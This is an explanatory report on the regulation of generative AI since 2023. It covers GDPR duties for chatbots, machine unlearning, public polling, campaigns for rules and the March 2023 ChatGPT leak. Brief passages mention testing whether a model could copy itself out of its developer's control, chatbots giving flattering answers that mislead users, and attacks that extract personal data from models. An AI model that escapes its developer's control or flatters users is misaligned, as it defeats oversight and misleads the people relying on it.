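# Regulation of generative AI services since 2023: the pressure for rules and the duties proposed

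## What data-protection law already required of a chatbot

Generative AI services produce text, images, audio or video at a user's request. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Within a few months, regulators, legislators and campaigners on three continents were asking what the company behind such a service, the provider, owes its users and the people whose data it used to build the product. Some authorities have since applied existing laws, as Italy, Korea and Canada did with their data-protection laws. Lawmakers in China, the European Union and several US states wrote new duties specifically for AI.

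Data-protection law came first because it was already in force. Its most detailed version is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. It governs the processing of personal data. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person, and processing is practically anything done with it, including collecting, storing, disclosing and deleting it. The duties fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. European authorities treat OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT. OpenAI is American, but Article 3 also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, whether or not those people pay.

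### Where a chatbot handles personal data

Chatbots involve personal data in their training, their conversations and their answers. A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, much of it collected by web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. News stories, forum threads and personal websites name many people, most of whom have never dealt with the provider. Users also type in information about themselves and others. The provider stores these chats, its staff may review some of them, and it may use some to train later models. The chatbot's answers also contain both true and false statements about people.

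### The duties, article by article

Under Article 6, any use of personal data needs one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. For users' chats, a provider can ask for consent or argue that it needs the chat to deliver the service. For scraped text, it cannot collect consent from everyone whose name appears on the public web, and it has no contract with them. Providers therefore rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The Irish law firm Philip Lee notes that OpenAI did so for ChatGPT's scraping.

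The legitimate-interests basis has a three-step test. The controller must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. Companies have long liked this basis for its flexibility, according to Privacy World's *Balancing the Scales* (2024), though the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2024) describes the authorities' newer guidelines on it as stringent.

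A provider can usually name an interest easily. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data-protection authorities, later set out the test for AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the opinion gives the development of a conversational agent as a possible example. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted, in a case about the Dutch tennis association, that a purely commercial interest may count. Necessity is harder to show, because the provider has to rule out less intrusive ways to achieve the same end, and the amount of personal data involved weighs against it. If a model trained on text without names would do nearly as well, the provider has to justify using text that includes them.

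The balancing step depends heavily on what people could reasonably have expected. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether the data was public, what privacy settings the source site offered, what relationship the person has with the company, and whether the person knows the data is online. A scraper collects data about ministers quoted in newspapers in the same run as data about a teenager who once posted on a forum under her own name, although the balancing would produce different results for them.

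Article 9 gives stricter protection to data about health, sex life, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and a few other matters. It prohibits the use of such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the controller needs that exception in addition to a legal basis. For scraped text, the exception most likely to apply is the one for data that the person has "manifestly made public". In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice read this exception narrowly, holding that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to everyone. The court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A scrape of the web is a clear example of such a set.

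Article 5 lists principles that apply whatever the legal basis. Fairness rules out uses that mislead people or harm them unjustifiably. Data minimisation limits the controller to the data it needs for its purpose, and purpose limitation stops it from reusing that data for something incompatible. Accuracy requires it to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify wrong data without delay. The controller must also be able to prove that it complies. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires the controller to build in safeguards when it plans the system, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. For a chatbot, that could mean stripping addresses and phone numbers from the training text, or leaving chats out of training unless the user opts in.

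Providers must also tell people how their data is used, and Article 12 requires them to do so in plain language. When a provider collects data directly from a person, as with a user's own chats, Article 13 requires notice at the time of collection, covering the purposes, the legal basis, the storage period and the person's rights. When the data comes from elsewhere, as with scraping, Article 14 requires much the same information plus the source, normally within a month. A provider cannot write to everyone whose data it scrapes from the web, and Article 14(5)(b) excuses notice that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider that relies on this exemption must still protect the people concerned, for instance by publishing the information, and the EDPB insists that it meet the exemption's conditions in full.

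People can use that information to exercise several rights over their data. Article 15 gives them a right to find out whether a company is processing data about them, and to get a copy. Article 16 gives a right to correction, and Article 17 a right to erasure on certain grounds, including that the company processed the data unlawfully. Article 18 lets people restrict the use of their data while they dispute its accuracy. Under Article 21 they can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure, so a company that relies on legitimate interests exposes itself to deletion requests later. Companies have one month to respond to any of these requests, or three in complicated cases. Under Article 12(2), a company may refuse a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify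 the person in its data, an exception that matters a great deal for AI.

Articles 33 and 34 cover personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The controller must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A late notification must include reasons for the delay. The controller can provide details in stages, and must keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

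The threshold for telling the people affected is higher, because the breach must be likely to create a *high* risk for them. Even then, the controller need not tell them if encryption made the data unreadable or later measures removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller makes a public announcement instead. These were the rules in 2023. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, would change parts of the GDPR, and the EDPB gave an opinion on it in February 2026.

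Article 33 of the GDPR requires reports only of personal data breaches, which must involve a failure of security. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice or accuse a real person of an invented crime without any such failure, and in those cases Article 33 requires no report.

### One sentence, from the chat window to a later answer

Suppose a user types "My friend Anna Keller has multiple sclerosis. How can I help her?" without Anna's knowledge. The first sentence is personal data about Anna, and Article 9 applies because it reveals information about her health.

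**Storage.** As soon as the provider saves the chat, it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for Anna's data. The user's consent does not help, because the data is Anna's, and she has not published her diagnosis, so it is hard to see which of the ten exceptions would fit. The provider must give the user a notice under Article 13 and Anna one under Article 14, but it has no address for Anna and may not even realise that the chat mentions her. Presumably it would plead disproportionate effort and point to a general notice on its website. The problem is common. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) describes children telling chatbots personal details that the services never meant to collect, with no guarantee that these stay out of later model updates.

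If a software fault shows the chat to a stranger, the 72 hours start when the provider becomes aware of the breach. A high risk would be easy to argue because the chat includes a full name next to a diagnosis, so the provider would probably have to tell those affected as well. It can email the user, but it can reach Anna only through a public announcement, if she happens to see it.

Training the provider's next model on the chat is a new purpose, so Article 13(3) requires the provider to tell the user beforehand. Unless it has consent, the provider must also consider under Article 6(4) whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking into account the sensitivity of health data.

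Training also changes what there is to delete. In the chat log, Anna's sentence is a record that an engineer can find. Training on the sentence only slightly adjusts some of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and creates no entry for Anna Keller in the model. The sentence may leave no recoverable trace, or the model may reproduce it word for word when given the right prompt. European regulators have since concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so authorities must judge each model on its facts.

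**Erasure.** Anna hears about the chat and asks the provider to delete her data. The provider can remove the log entry with ordinary engineering, though copies and caches cause some trouble. *Memory Undone* (2026) points out that this does not remove the data's influence on models that have already been trained.

It is much less clear what the provider should do about the model. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, reviewed the legal and technical literature and concluded that many GDPR requirements cannot yet be met in practice. The first difficulty is finding Anna's data in the model. Searching the training data is not enough, because a model memorises only some of it. In the most mature kind of audit, developers plant random strings ("canaries") in the training data and later test whether the model leaks them, which reveals something about leakage in general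 but very little about Anna's diagnosis. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, accepts that providers generally cannot identify a particular person inside a model today, which makes the exemption in Article 12(2) available to them. Graßhoff and colleagues find the argument reasonable as the law stands, but warn that a broad reading would give companies a "dangerous loophole".

The most thorough way for a provider to comply is to retrain the model from scratch without Anna's sentence. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) estimates that this may cost millions of dollars and take weeks for a large model. The next person's request would start the process again. Juliussen and colleagues, legal scholars quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, say Anna can insist on retraining under Article 17, because only full retraining has a proven guarantee. CNIL, however, says a provider may in principle refuse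 on grounds of cost.

An alternative that needs less computation is machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Exact versions have formal guarantees, but for large language models such guarantees "remain elusive", according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). Approximate versions suppress the data's influence but can leave traces, and a model may deteriorate badly as the number of deletions grows. A filter that blocks any answer about Anna Keller needs even less computation and may well spare her embarrassment, but it does not remove her diagnosis from the model's parameters if it is stored there.

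Anna might then reasonably want proof. A provider can compare the model before and after unlearning, but *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that any statistic that distinguishes the deleted data from the rest could also reveal to an outsider that the data was once in the model. In some experiments, attackers who could query both versions reconstructed the deleted data. Other companies may also have built products on the original model by now. Article 19 requires the provider to pass the erasure on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or disproportionate, but firms in these supply chains typically know only the companies they deal with directly.

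If somebody asks the chatbot about Anna Keller months later and it repeats her diagnosis, the provider is disclosing health data and must again comply with Article 9. If the chatbot instead falsely says that she has leukaemia or a conviction for fraud, the statement is still personal data about her, and she can invoke the accuracy principle and the right to correction.

Chatbots have given false answers about real people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and was told that he had murdered his own children. ChatGPT also included an American law professor in a list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post report that does not exist. According to CPO Magazine, the chatbot answered repeated questions about the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, with various wrong dates and never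 said that it lacked a source.

A wrong date of birth in a customer database can be overwritten, but a language model has no such field to edit. It produces a likely continuation of the prompt, so a false date can appear in one answer and not in the next, and the provider may have no wrong record to correct. Changing the model itself would take unlearning followed by relearning, with all the difficulties described above. The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT observed in May 2024 that OpenAI suggested erasure to users where correction was not technically feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. OpenAI also warned users that answers might be wrong, which the taskforce thought helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says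 EDPB* (2024).

### Enough law, or the wrong concepts?

European authorities had little doubt that the GDPR covered chatbots. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) starts from the premise that language models are trained on personal data and that the companies running them must comply. On this view, the law was already in place in 2023 but enforcement was missing. There are good reasons for this view. Regulators can determine whether a provider had a legal basis for scraping, told people about it, respected their objections and reported a leak on time without any theory of how neural networks store information. The GDPR is also deliberately neutral about technology, and phrases such as "every reasonable step" leave room for what engineers can actually do. A supporter might add that a company unable to delete anything from its model should have considered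 this before training, because Article 25 required it to.

Critics answer that the difficulty lies in the GDPR's concepts, which treat data as either there or gone, while a trained model has only some probability of producing a given sentence. One scholar whom Graßhoff and colleagues cite complains of "outdated metaphors like remembering and forgetting". Li and colleagues object instead to the weight that regulators place on accuracy. Users trust a chatbot more when it is right more often, so they check its answers less and the remaining errors can do more damage. Flattering or oversimplified answers can also pass a test of factual accuracy and still mislead. Li and colleagues still want providers to improve accuracy, but with other safeguards as well, such as answers that express uncertainty.

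The critics are persuasive about the inside of the model. Their objections are much weaker against the duties on scraping, chat logs, notice and breaches, where the old concepts work tolerably well. Even inside the model, an authority can still ask what the provider did to keep personal data out of the training text, or how it handles complaints about false answers. But the text of the GDPR does not settle Anna's request. Juliussen and colleagues disagree with CNIL about whether Article 17 lets her have the model retrained.

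## Who pressed for rules in 2023, and what they asked for

Before ChatGPT, few people outside data-protection offices had much reason to think about these duties. The chatbot passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, a record for a web application, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*. That figure is a rough estimate that analysts at the bank UBS made from web traffic. Between 22 and 30 March 2023, a nonprofit published an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, campaigners in Washington filed a complaint against OpenAI, European consumer groups asked for investigations, and Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data.

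### Public opinion in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, Pew Research Center (2023), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT which concerned them more as chatbots become more widespread. 67% said that government will not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 31% said that it will go too far. Majorities of both parties, 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, were more concerned that government will not go far enough.

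Two things weaken the result a little. Only 24% of the people who had heard of ChatGPT had ever used it, so most respondents were judging a product they knew from the news. Pew also offered no middle answer, so anyone who thought the rules were about right had to pick a side.

A few weeks later, Pew asked 11,201 adults about AI in daily life more generally. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in December to 47% in August, while the share who were more excited fell from 23% to 15%. ChatGPT became famous during those months, but the poll cannot separate its effect from that of other news about AI.

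Three of Pew's 2023 questions match or nearly match questions from 2026. The later figures come from Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*; the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*; and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults.

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 | Difference between the questions |
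|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% and 9% (Park) | None |
| Regulation | 67% worry that government will not go far enough on chatbots (Pew Research Center) | 65% say government has done "too little" on AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | A fear about the future against a verdict on the past; chatbots against all AI; people who had heard of ChatGPT against all adults |
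| Personal information | 53% say AI does more to hurt than help privacy (Pew Research Center) | 71% expect AI to make their information less secure (Gottfried and colleagues) | Present effect against future effect; "private" against "secure" |

Answers to the daily-life question, which kept its wording, have hardly changed since 2023. The yearly figures in between were 51% and 50%. Gallup (2026), using its own questions, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, so the stability in Pew's results may partly reflect its choice of questions.

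The most quoted poll of autumn 2026 was about the speed of AI development, not its regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. In the survey, 64% said AI is developing too fast. Another 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The 64% is not an update of Pew's 67%, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still distrust new rules, or want strict privacy rules and have no opinion about speed.

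Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. Wording did affect the size of each group. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it (37% in Pew's survey). When they don't, both the negative and positive shares grow, as in the Quinnipiac poll, where 55% said AI would do more harm than good and 34% said the reverse. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac question from September 2026, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival", and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That conclusion slightly overstates the result, since almost half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned, and the question was about a possibility.

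Americans also doubt that their government would regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to do so, up from 62% in 2024, and Fox News has measured similar distrust among registered voters since 2023. These polls show that voters want more regulation but don't expect to get it. They don't show whether politicians should address scraping, leaks or false answers first.

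### Campaigners, complainants and plaintiffs

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, issued an open letter on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts checking compliance. The signatories also asked lawmakers for dedicated AI regulators, liability for harm, and watermarks that help people recognise generated material.

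No major laboratory announced a pause. Even full compliance would have changed nothing for ChatGPT's users, because the letter's signatories were worried about the next models. ChatGPT could have stayed online with the same training data and chat logs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their criticism of large language models objected at the time that the letter distracted from harms already happening. They wanted a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data.

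The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, complained about OpenAI's existing model, GPT-4, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. It filed the complaint on 30 March and supplemented it on 10 July, according to Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The group called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy. It asked the agency to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4, require independent assessments before and after any release, and write baseline rules for the whole generative AI market. It also asked for a public channel for reporting incidents with GPT-4, modelled on the one Americans use to report fraud. Such a channel would have covered the invented accusations and dangerous advice that Article 33 of the GDPR leaves out. The FTC sent OpenAI a long list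 of questions that summer.

On the same day in March, BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, asked EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. It argued that the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, would not apply for years and that consumers had too little protection in the meantime. The Norwegian Consumer Council published a long report on generative AI in June, and consumer groups in several countries joined it in asking authorities to enforce existing laws.

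Individuals used the GDPR to complain about ChatGPT. The French data protection authority, CNIL, received at least five such complaints, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Zoé Vilain, a lawyer, said that OpenAI had not shown her a privacy policy when she signed up and had not properly answered her request for her data. Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained that the chatbot made up details of his biography.

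The Polish case was the most complete of these. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, found errors in a biography that ChatGPT wrote about him and tried unsuccessfully to get OpenAI to correct them. He also asked what data about him the company had used for training and considered the answer inadequate. His complaint to the Polish authority covered access, correction, transparency, fairness and data protection by design, which are most of the grounds someone in Anna Keller's position could invoke. None of this has led to a ruling that she could cite. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

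The United States had no general federal privacy law, so American plaintiffs based their claims on older statutes. On 28 June 2023 sixteen people, identified only by initials, filed a class action in California against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. They alleged that OpenAI had scraped enormous quantities of personal information from the web without consent. They asked the court to freeze commercial access to the products until OpenAI adopted safeguards, including disclosing what it collected and letting people opt out. They withdrew the suit in September.

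Authors sued over copyright in the same week of June, and the novelists Jonathan Franzen and John Grisham joined a similar suit in September. They objected that OpenAI had copied their books for training without permission, and OpenAI answered that American law allows this as fair use. A Georgia radio host also sued for defamation in June after ChatGPT accused him of embezzling money, according to The Regulatory Review. Copyright and privacy suits can concern the same scraped data, but the remedies differ. An author can be satisfied with licensing a book, but someone whose medical history is in the training text probably wants it removed.

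### What officials asked for

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation of AI on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology. He proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts would audit compliance.

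The other two witnesses disagreed with him and with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and to require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine.

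Personal data was a side issue that day. When a senator asked about privacy, Altman said that people should at minimum be able to keep their data out of training and delete it easily. An opt-out works for account holders who can find the setting, but it offers less to people named in scraped text, most of whom do not know that they have anything to opt out of. In September, Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published a legislative framework centred on licensing.

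Data-protection authorities, meanwhile, argued that much of the necessary law already existed. In June, the authorities of the G7 countries met in Tokyo and issued a joint statement on generative AI. They said that developers need a legal basis for the personal data they use in training and in operation, and should take particular care with children's data. Developers should also build privacy into the design of their products, collect no more data than they need, and guard against attacks that extract personal data from a model. They should check that answers about people are accurate, explain what they do, and let people see, correct and erase their data. Nearly all of these duties are familiar from the GDPR. The newest, guarding against attacks on models, applies the existing duty of security.

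In October the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, adopted a similar resolution that included purpose limitation among its principles. Neither text is binding, but in practice they helped providers in countries with very different laws anticipate regulators' questions, and served as a reply to the claim that nobody had rules for chatbots.

Twelve authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, issued a third statement in August, addressed mainly to social media companies. They warned that personal data on a public page is still subject to privacy law, and that sites must protect it against unlawful scraping. In many countries, they added, a mass scrape can count as a data breach that the site has to report. Read literally, this means that a developer collecting training text could oblige the scraped site to notify an authority,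 provided the site detected the scraping.

### The case against new rules

Eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. He objected that the draft could classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems and subject them to all the obligations for that category. OpenAI had made the same case privately in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, arguing that its earlier model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine reported this in June 2023, based on documents released by the European Commission.

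One way to reconcile the two positions is that the licences Altman proposed would have applied to highly capable future models, while the European draft would have applied to a product already on sale. A less charitable explanation is that the European draft was close to becoming law, while a licensing agency did not exist and might never exist.

On 30 June more than 150 executives from European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, published an open letter against the draft AI Act that the European Parliament had approved two weeks earlier. They objected that it heavily regulated the models underlying chatbots, regardless of their use. They warned that compliance costs and liability risks would drive innovative companies and investors abroad, and that Europe would lose ground to the United States. They asked the EU to write only broad principles into law and leave the details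 to a specialised body of experts. One of the organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was also an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a new French developer of language models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead of the rules in the Parliament's draft.

The executives' argument is about cost, whereas Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, questions whether many of the proposed rules are needed. A chatbot competes with other chatbots, newspapers, search engines, books and broadcasters. Users who compare these sources can notice when a chatbot gives bad information and switch to another, so the provider has a commercial reason to improve.

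Zhang supports this with the history of American communications law. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to present controversial issues fairly, on the theory that radio frequencies were scarce and one-sided stations could distort democracy. It abolished the rule in 1987, when there were many more stations and other media. In 2018 it likewise dropped most of its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, because it considered competition between providers sufficient. Rules can also make matters worse. Small companies struggle to afford compliance, so the market concentrates, and regulators then see a reason for harsher rules. Zhang cites research that found such concentration after the GDPR.

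Zhang concludes that content bans, licensing, compulsory curation of training data and schemes for reporting bad answers are poorly designed for the problem. Requirements for transparency, audits and tracing generated text to its source pass the test if they are well drafted, because they help people compare. Zhang makes exceptions for privacy and copyright, where the market may fail and rules are justified.

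The history is less one-sided than this. The commission kept the broadcasting rule for 38 years and dropped it only after competitors had appeared, so the episode fits equally well with regulating first and relaxing later. The commission restored its net neutrality rules in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025 because the agency lacked the legal power to impose them, not because the judges thought the market was working.

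Figures from 2026 further support the argument. Americans have a choice of chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini and 17% Microsoft's Copilot. Few depend on any of them for political information. Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of adults were asking chatbots about the 2026 elections. Labow reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but that figure includes people who only planned to and is not limited to chatbots.

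However, the outlets are less separate than the theory requires. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who doubts a chatbot and turns to a search engine may therefore get a second generated answer, from a model that was trained on much of the same text and may repeat the same mistake. Users can still scroll down to the links. But comparing answers takes effort, and Li and colleagues pointed out that users make that effort less often when a chatbot is usually right.

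The theory works best in a case like the radio host's. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and got the embezzlement story, but he had the court filing, saw that the story was false and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The theory works less well for the Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as the murderer of his own children. A neighbour who asked about him would have found no newspaper article denying the crime, because newspapers do not publish such denials about private citizens. The provider's customer in that exchange is also the neighbour, so the provider loses nothing if the neighbour is satisfied with the answer.

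The argument is fairly convincing against licensing and against rules on what chatbots may say about public affairs. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing fits Zhang's worry that large AI companies could capture their regulators. The argument is much weaker against the demands of Olejnik, the G7 authorities and the California plaintiffs, most of which fall under the privacy exception. Competition protects users least against leaks, because they can leave a provider that loses their data only if they find out about the loss. When ChatGPT exposed some users' data to others in March 2023, most of those affected depended on OpenAI to tell them.

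## The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 and Korea's penalty for late reporting

For about nine hours on Monday 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's data. Four months later Korea's data-protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), fined OpenAI about $2,800 for reporting the leak late, but did not penalise it for poor security.

### How one user's data reached another

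OpenAI's own account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the leak to a bug in redis-py, an open-source software library. ChatGPT's servers keep copies of user information in a cache, a fast temporary store that runs on a program called Redis, so that they don't have to query the main database each time. The library carries requests from the servers to the cache and brings back the answers. It keeps a pool of open connections and reuses each connection once a request is finished.

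Each connection works like two queues, one for requests and one for answers. Suppose a server requests the account details of a subscriber in Seoul, then cancels after sending the request but before collecting the answer. The answer still arrives and stays in the queue, and the library returns the connection to the pool. The server then uses the same connection to request the details of a subscriber in Lisbon. It takes the first answer in the queue, which contains the Seoul subscriber's details.

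Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data for the new request, and the server produced an error. If the type matched, the answer looked valid and the server displayed it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and inadvertently caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made mix-ups more likely.

Some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. If two people were active at around the same time, one may also have seen the first message of the other's new conversation. The bug could also reveal the names, email addresses and payment addresses of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, along with the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit cards. It did not expose full card numbers.

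OpenAI estimated that payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. It believed that far fewer people's details had reached a stranger, because someone had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the "Manage my subscription" page at the wrong moment. OpenAI gave no figure for exposed chat titles, which can reveal more than four digits of a card number, for instance if they name an illness.

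Users noticed the strange titles that same Monday, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline (Paganini, 2023, *OpenAI*). On Wednesday, Sam Altman acknowledged on Twitter that some users had seen other people's titles. OpenAI did not disclose the leak of payment data until Friday 24 March, when it published its technical account and said that it had contacted the affected subscribers. It had found that part of the leak "upon deeper investigation" but did not say on which day.

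### The ruling in Seoul

The PIPC opened an investigation on its own initiative that month, prompted by OpenAI's public notice and by press reports. On 6 April, more than two weeks after the leak, it was still checking whether any Korean subscribers' payment details had been exposed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Also Examines Whether ChatGPT Violates Personal Information Privacy*.

The commission announced its findings on 27 July. Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that the bug exposed the data of 687 Korean users. Korean law at the time required online companies to report a leak to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it, and OpenAI missed the deadline. The penalty was 3.6 million won, or $2,829 according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2023), which is about $4 per affected user.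 In the same announcement, the commission fined Meta 7.4 billion won, about 2,000 times as much, for using people's data for advertising without their consent.

The amount probably had little to do with what the commission thought of ChatGPT, since the fine for reporting a leak late seems to have been more or less fixed. In August 2026 the PIPC (2026) fined the phone company SK Telecom exactly the same sum for missing the same 24-hour deadline. In that case, a contractor had left the administrator page of an events website open to search engines for six weeks, exposing the names and phone numbers of 1,140 people.

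The commission did not penalise OpenAI for its security because the leak was caused by a previously unknown bug in open-source software. After meeting with technical experts, it concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of a company. This conclusion is defensible, since OpenAI could not have patched a bug that nobody knew about. But OpenAI's own server change triggered the bug. As part of its repairs, OpenAI added checks that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, and a stricter authority might have asked why a service that stores private conversations did not add them earlier.

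The commission also found faults unrelated to the bug. OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and the company apparently treated signing up as consent instead of asking for it separately. The policy was also unclear about which contractors handled the data, how OpenAI destroyed it, and who represented the company in Korea. OpenAI barred children under 13, but Korean law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14, so OpenAI's age limit did not cover 13-year-olds. OpenAI replied that it was new to offering a global service and would work with the commission to comply. The commission issued only recommendations on all of these points.

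Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission then inspected the wider market. In March 2024 it recommended improvements to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*. Italy's data-protection authority also faulted OpenAI under the GDPR for failing to report the leak, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

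### From 24 hours to 72, and from leaks to suspected leaks

Korea dropped the 24-hour deadline seven weeks after the ruling, when its amended data-protection law took effect on 15 September 2023. PIPC's *Amended Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) and its Enforcement Decree Become Effective* (2023) explains that the government wanted online and offline businesses to follow the same rules, including the same deadlines for reporting leaks. Both now have 72 hours, the same period as in the GDPR.

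The amendment also changed which leaks a company has to report. The *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* (English translation, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2024), which sets out the detailed rules, requires a company to tell the people affected, however few they are. The company must tell the authorities only if the leak involves at least 1,000 people, sensitive information or official identity numbers, or if someone broke in from outside. Even then, it need not report if it has traced the leak and left little risk to people, for instance by recovering and deleting the data.

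If the ChatGPT leak happened again under these rules, OpenAI might not have to report it to the commission. The 687 Koreans affected are below the threshold of 1,000, the cause was internal, and the last four digits of a credit card are not an identity number. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea* lists resident registration, driver's licence, passport and foreigner registration numbers as identity numbers. However, OpenAI might have to report the leak if the chat titles revealed sensitive information, which in Korean law includes health, political views and sexual orientation, because that category has no minimum number of people. A single title about a Korean user's diagnosis might be enough. Counting everyone whose titles were visible might also have brought the total above 1,000.

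Since 11 September 2026, Korean companies have also had to warn people about leaks that are only probable. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) describes two situations in which this applies. In the first, someone has gained unauthorised access to a system and the company suspects a leak but cannot easily tell whose data it involves. In the second, the company has confirmed that some people's data leaked and recognises that other people's may have too. The second is fairly close to OpenAI's position on the Monday, when users were already posting strangers' chat titles. Companies must give the warning within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and it must explain how people can limit the damage and seek redress.

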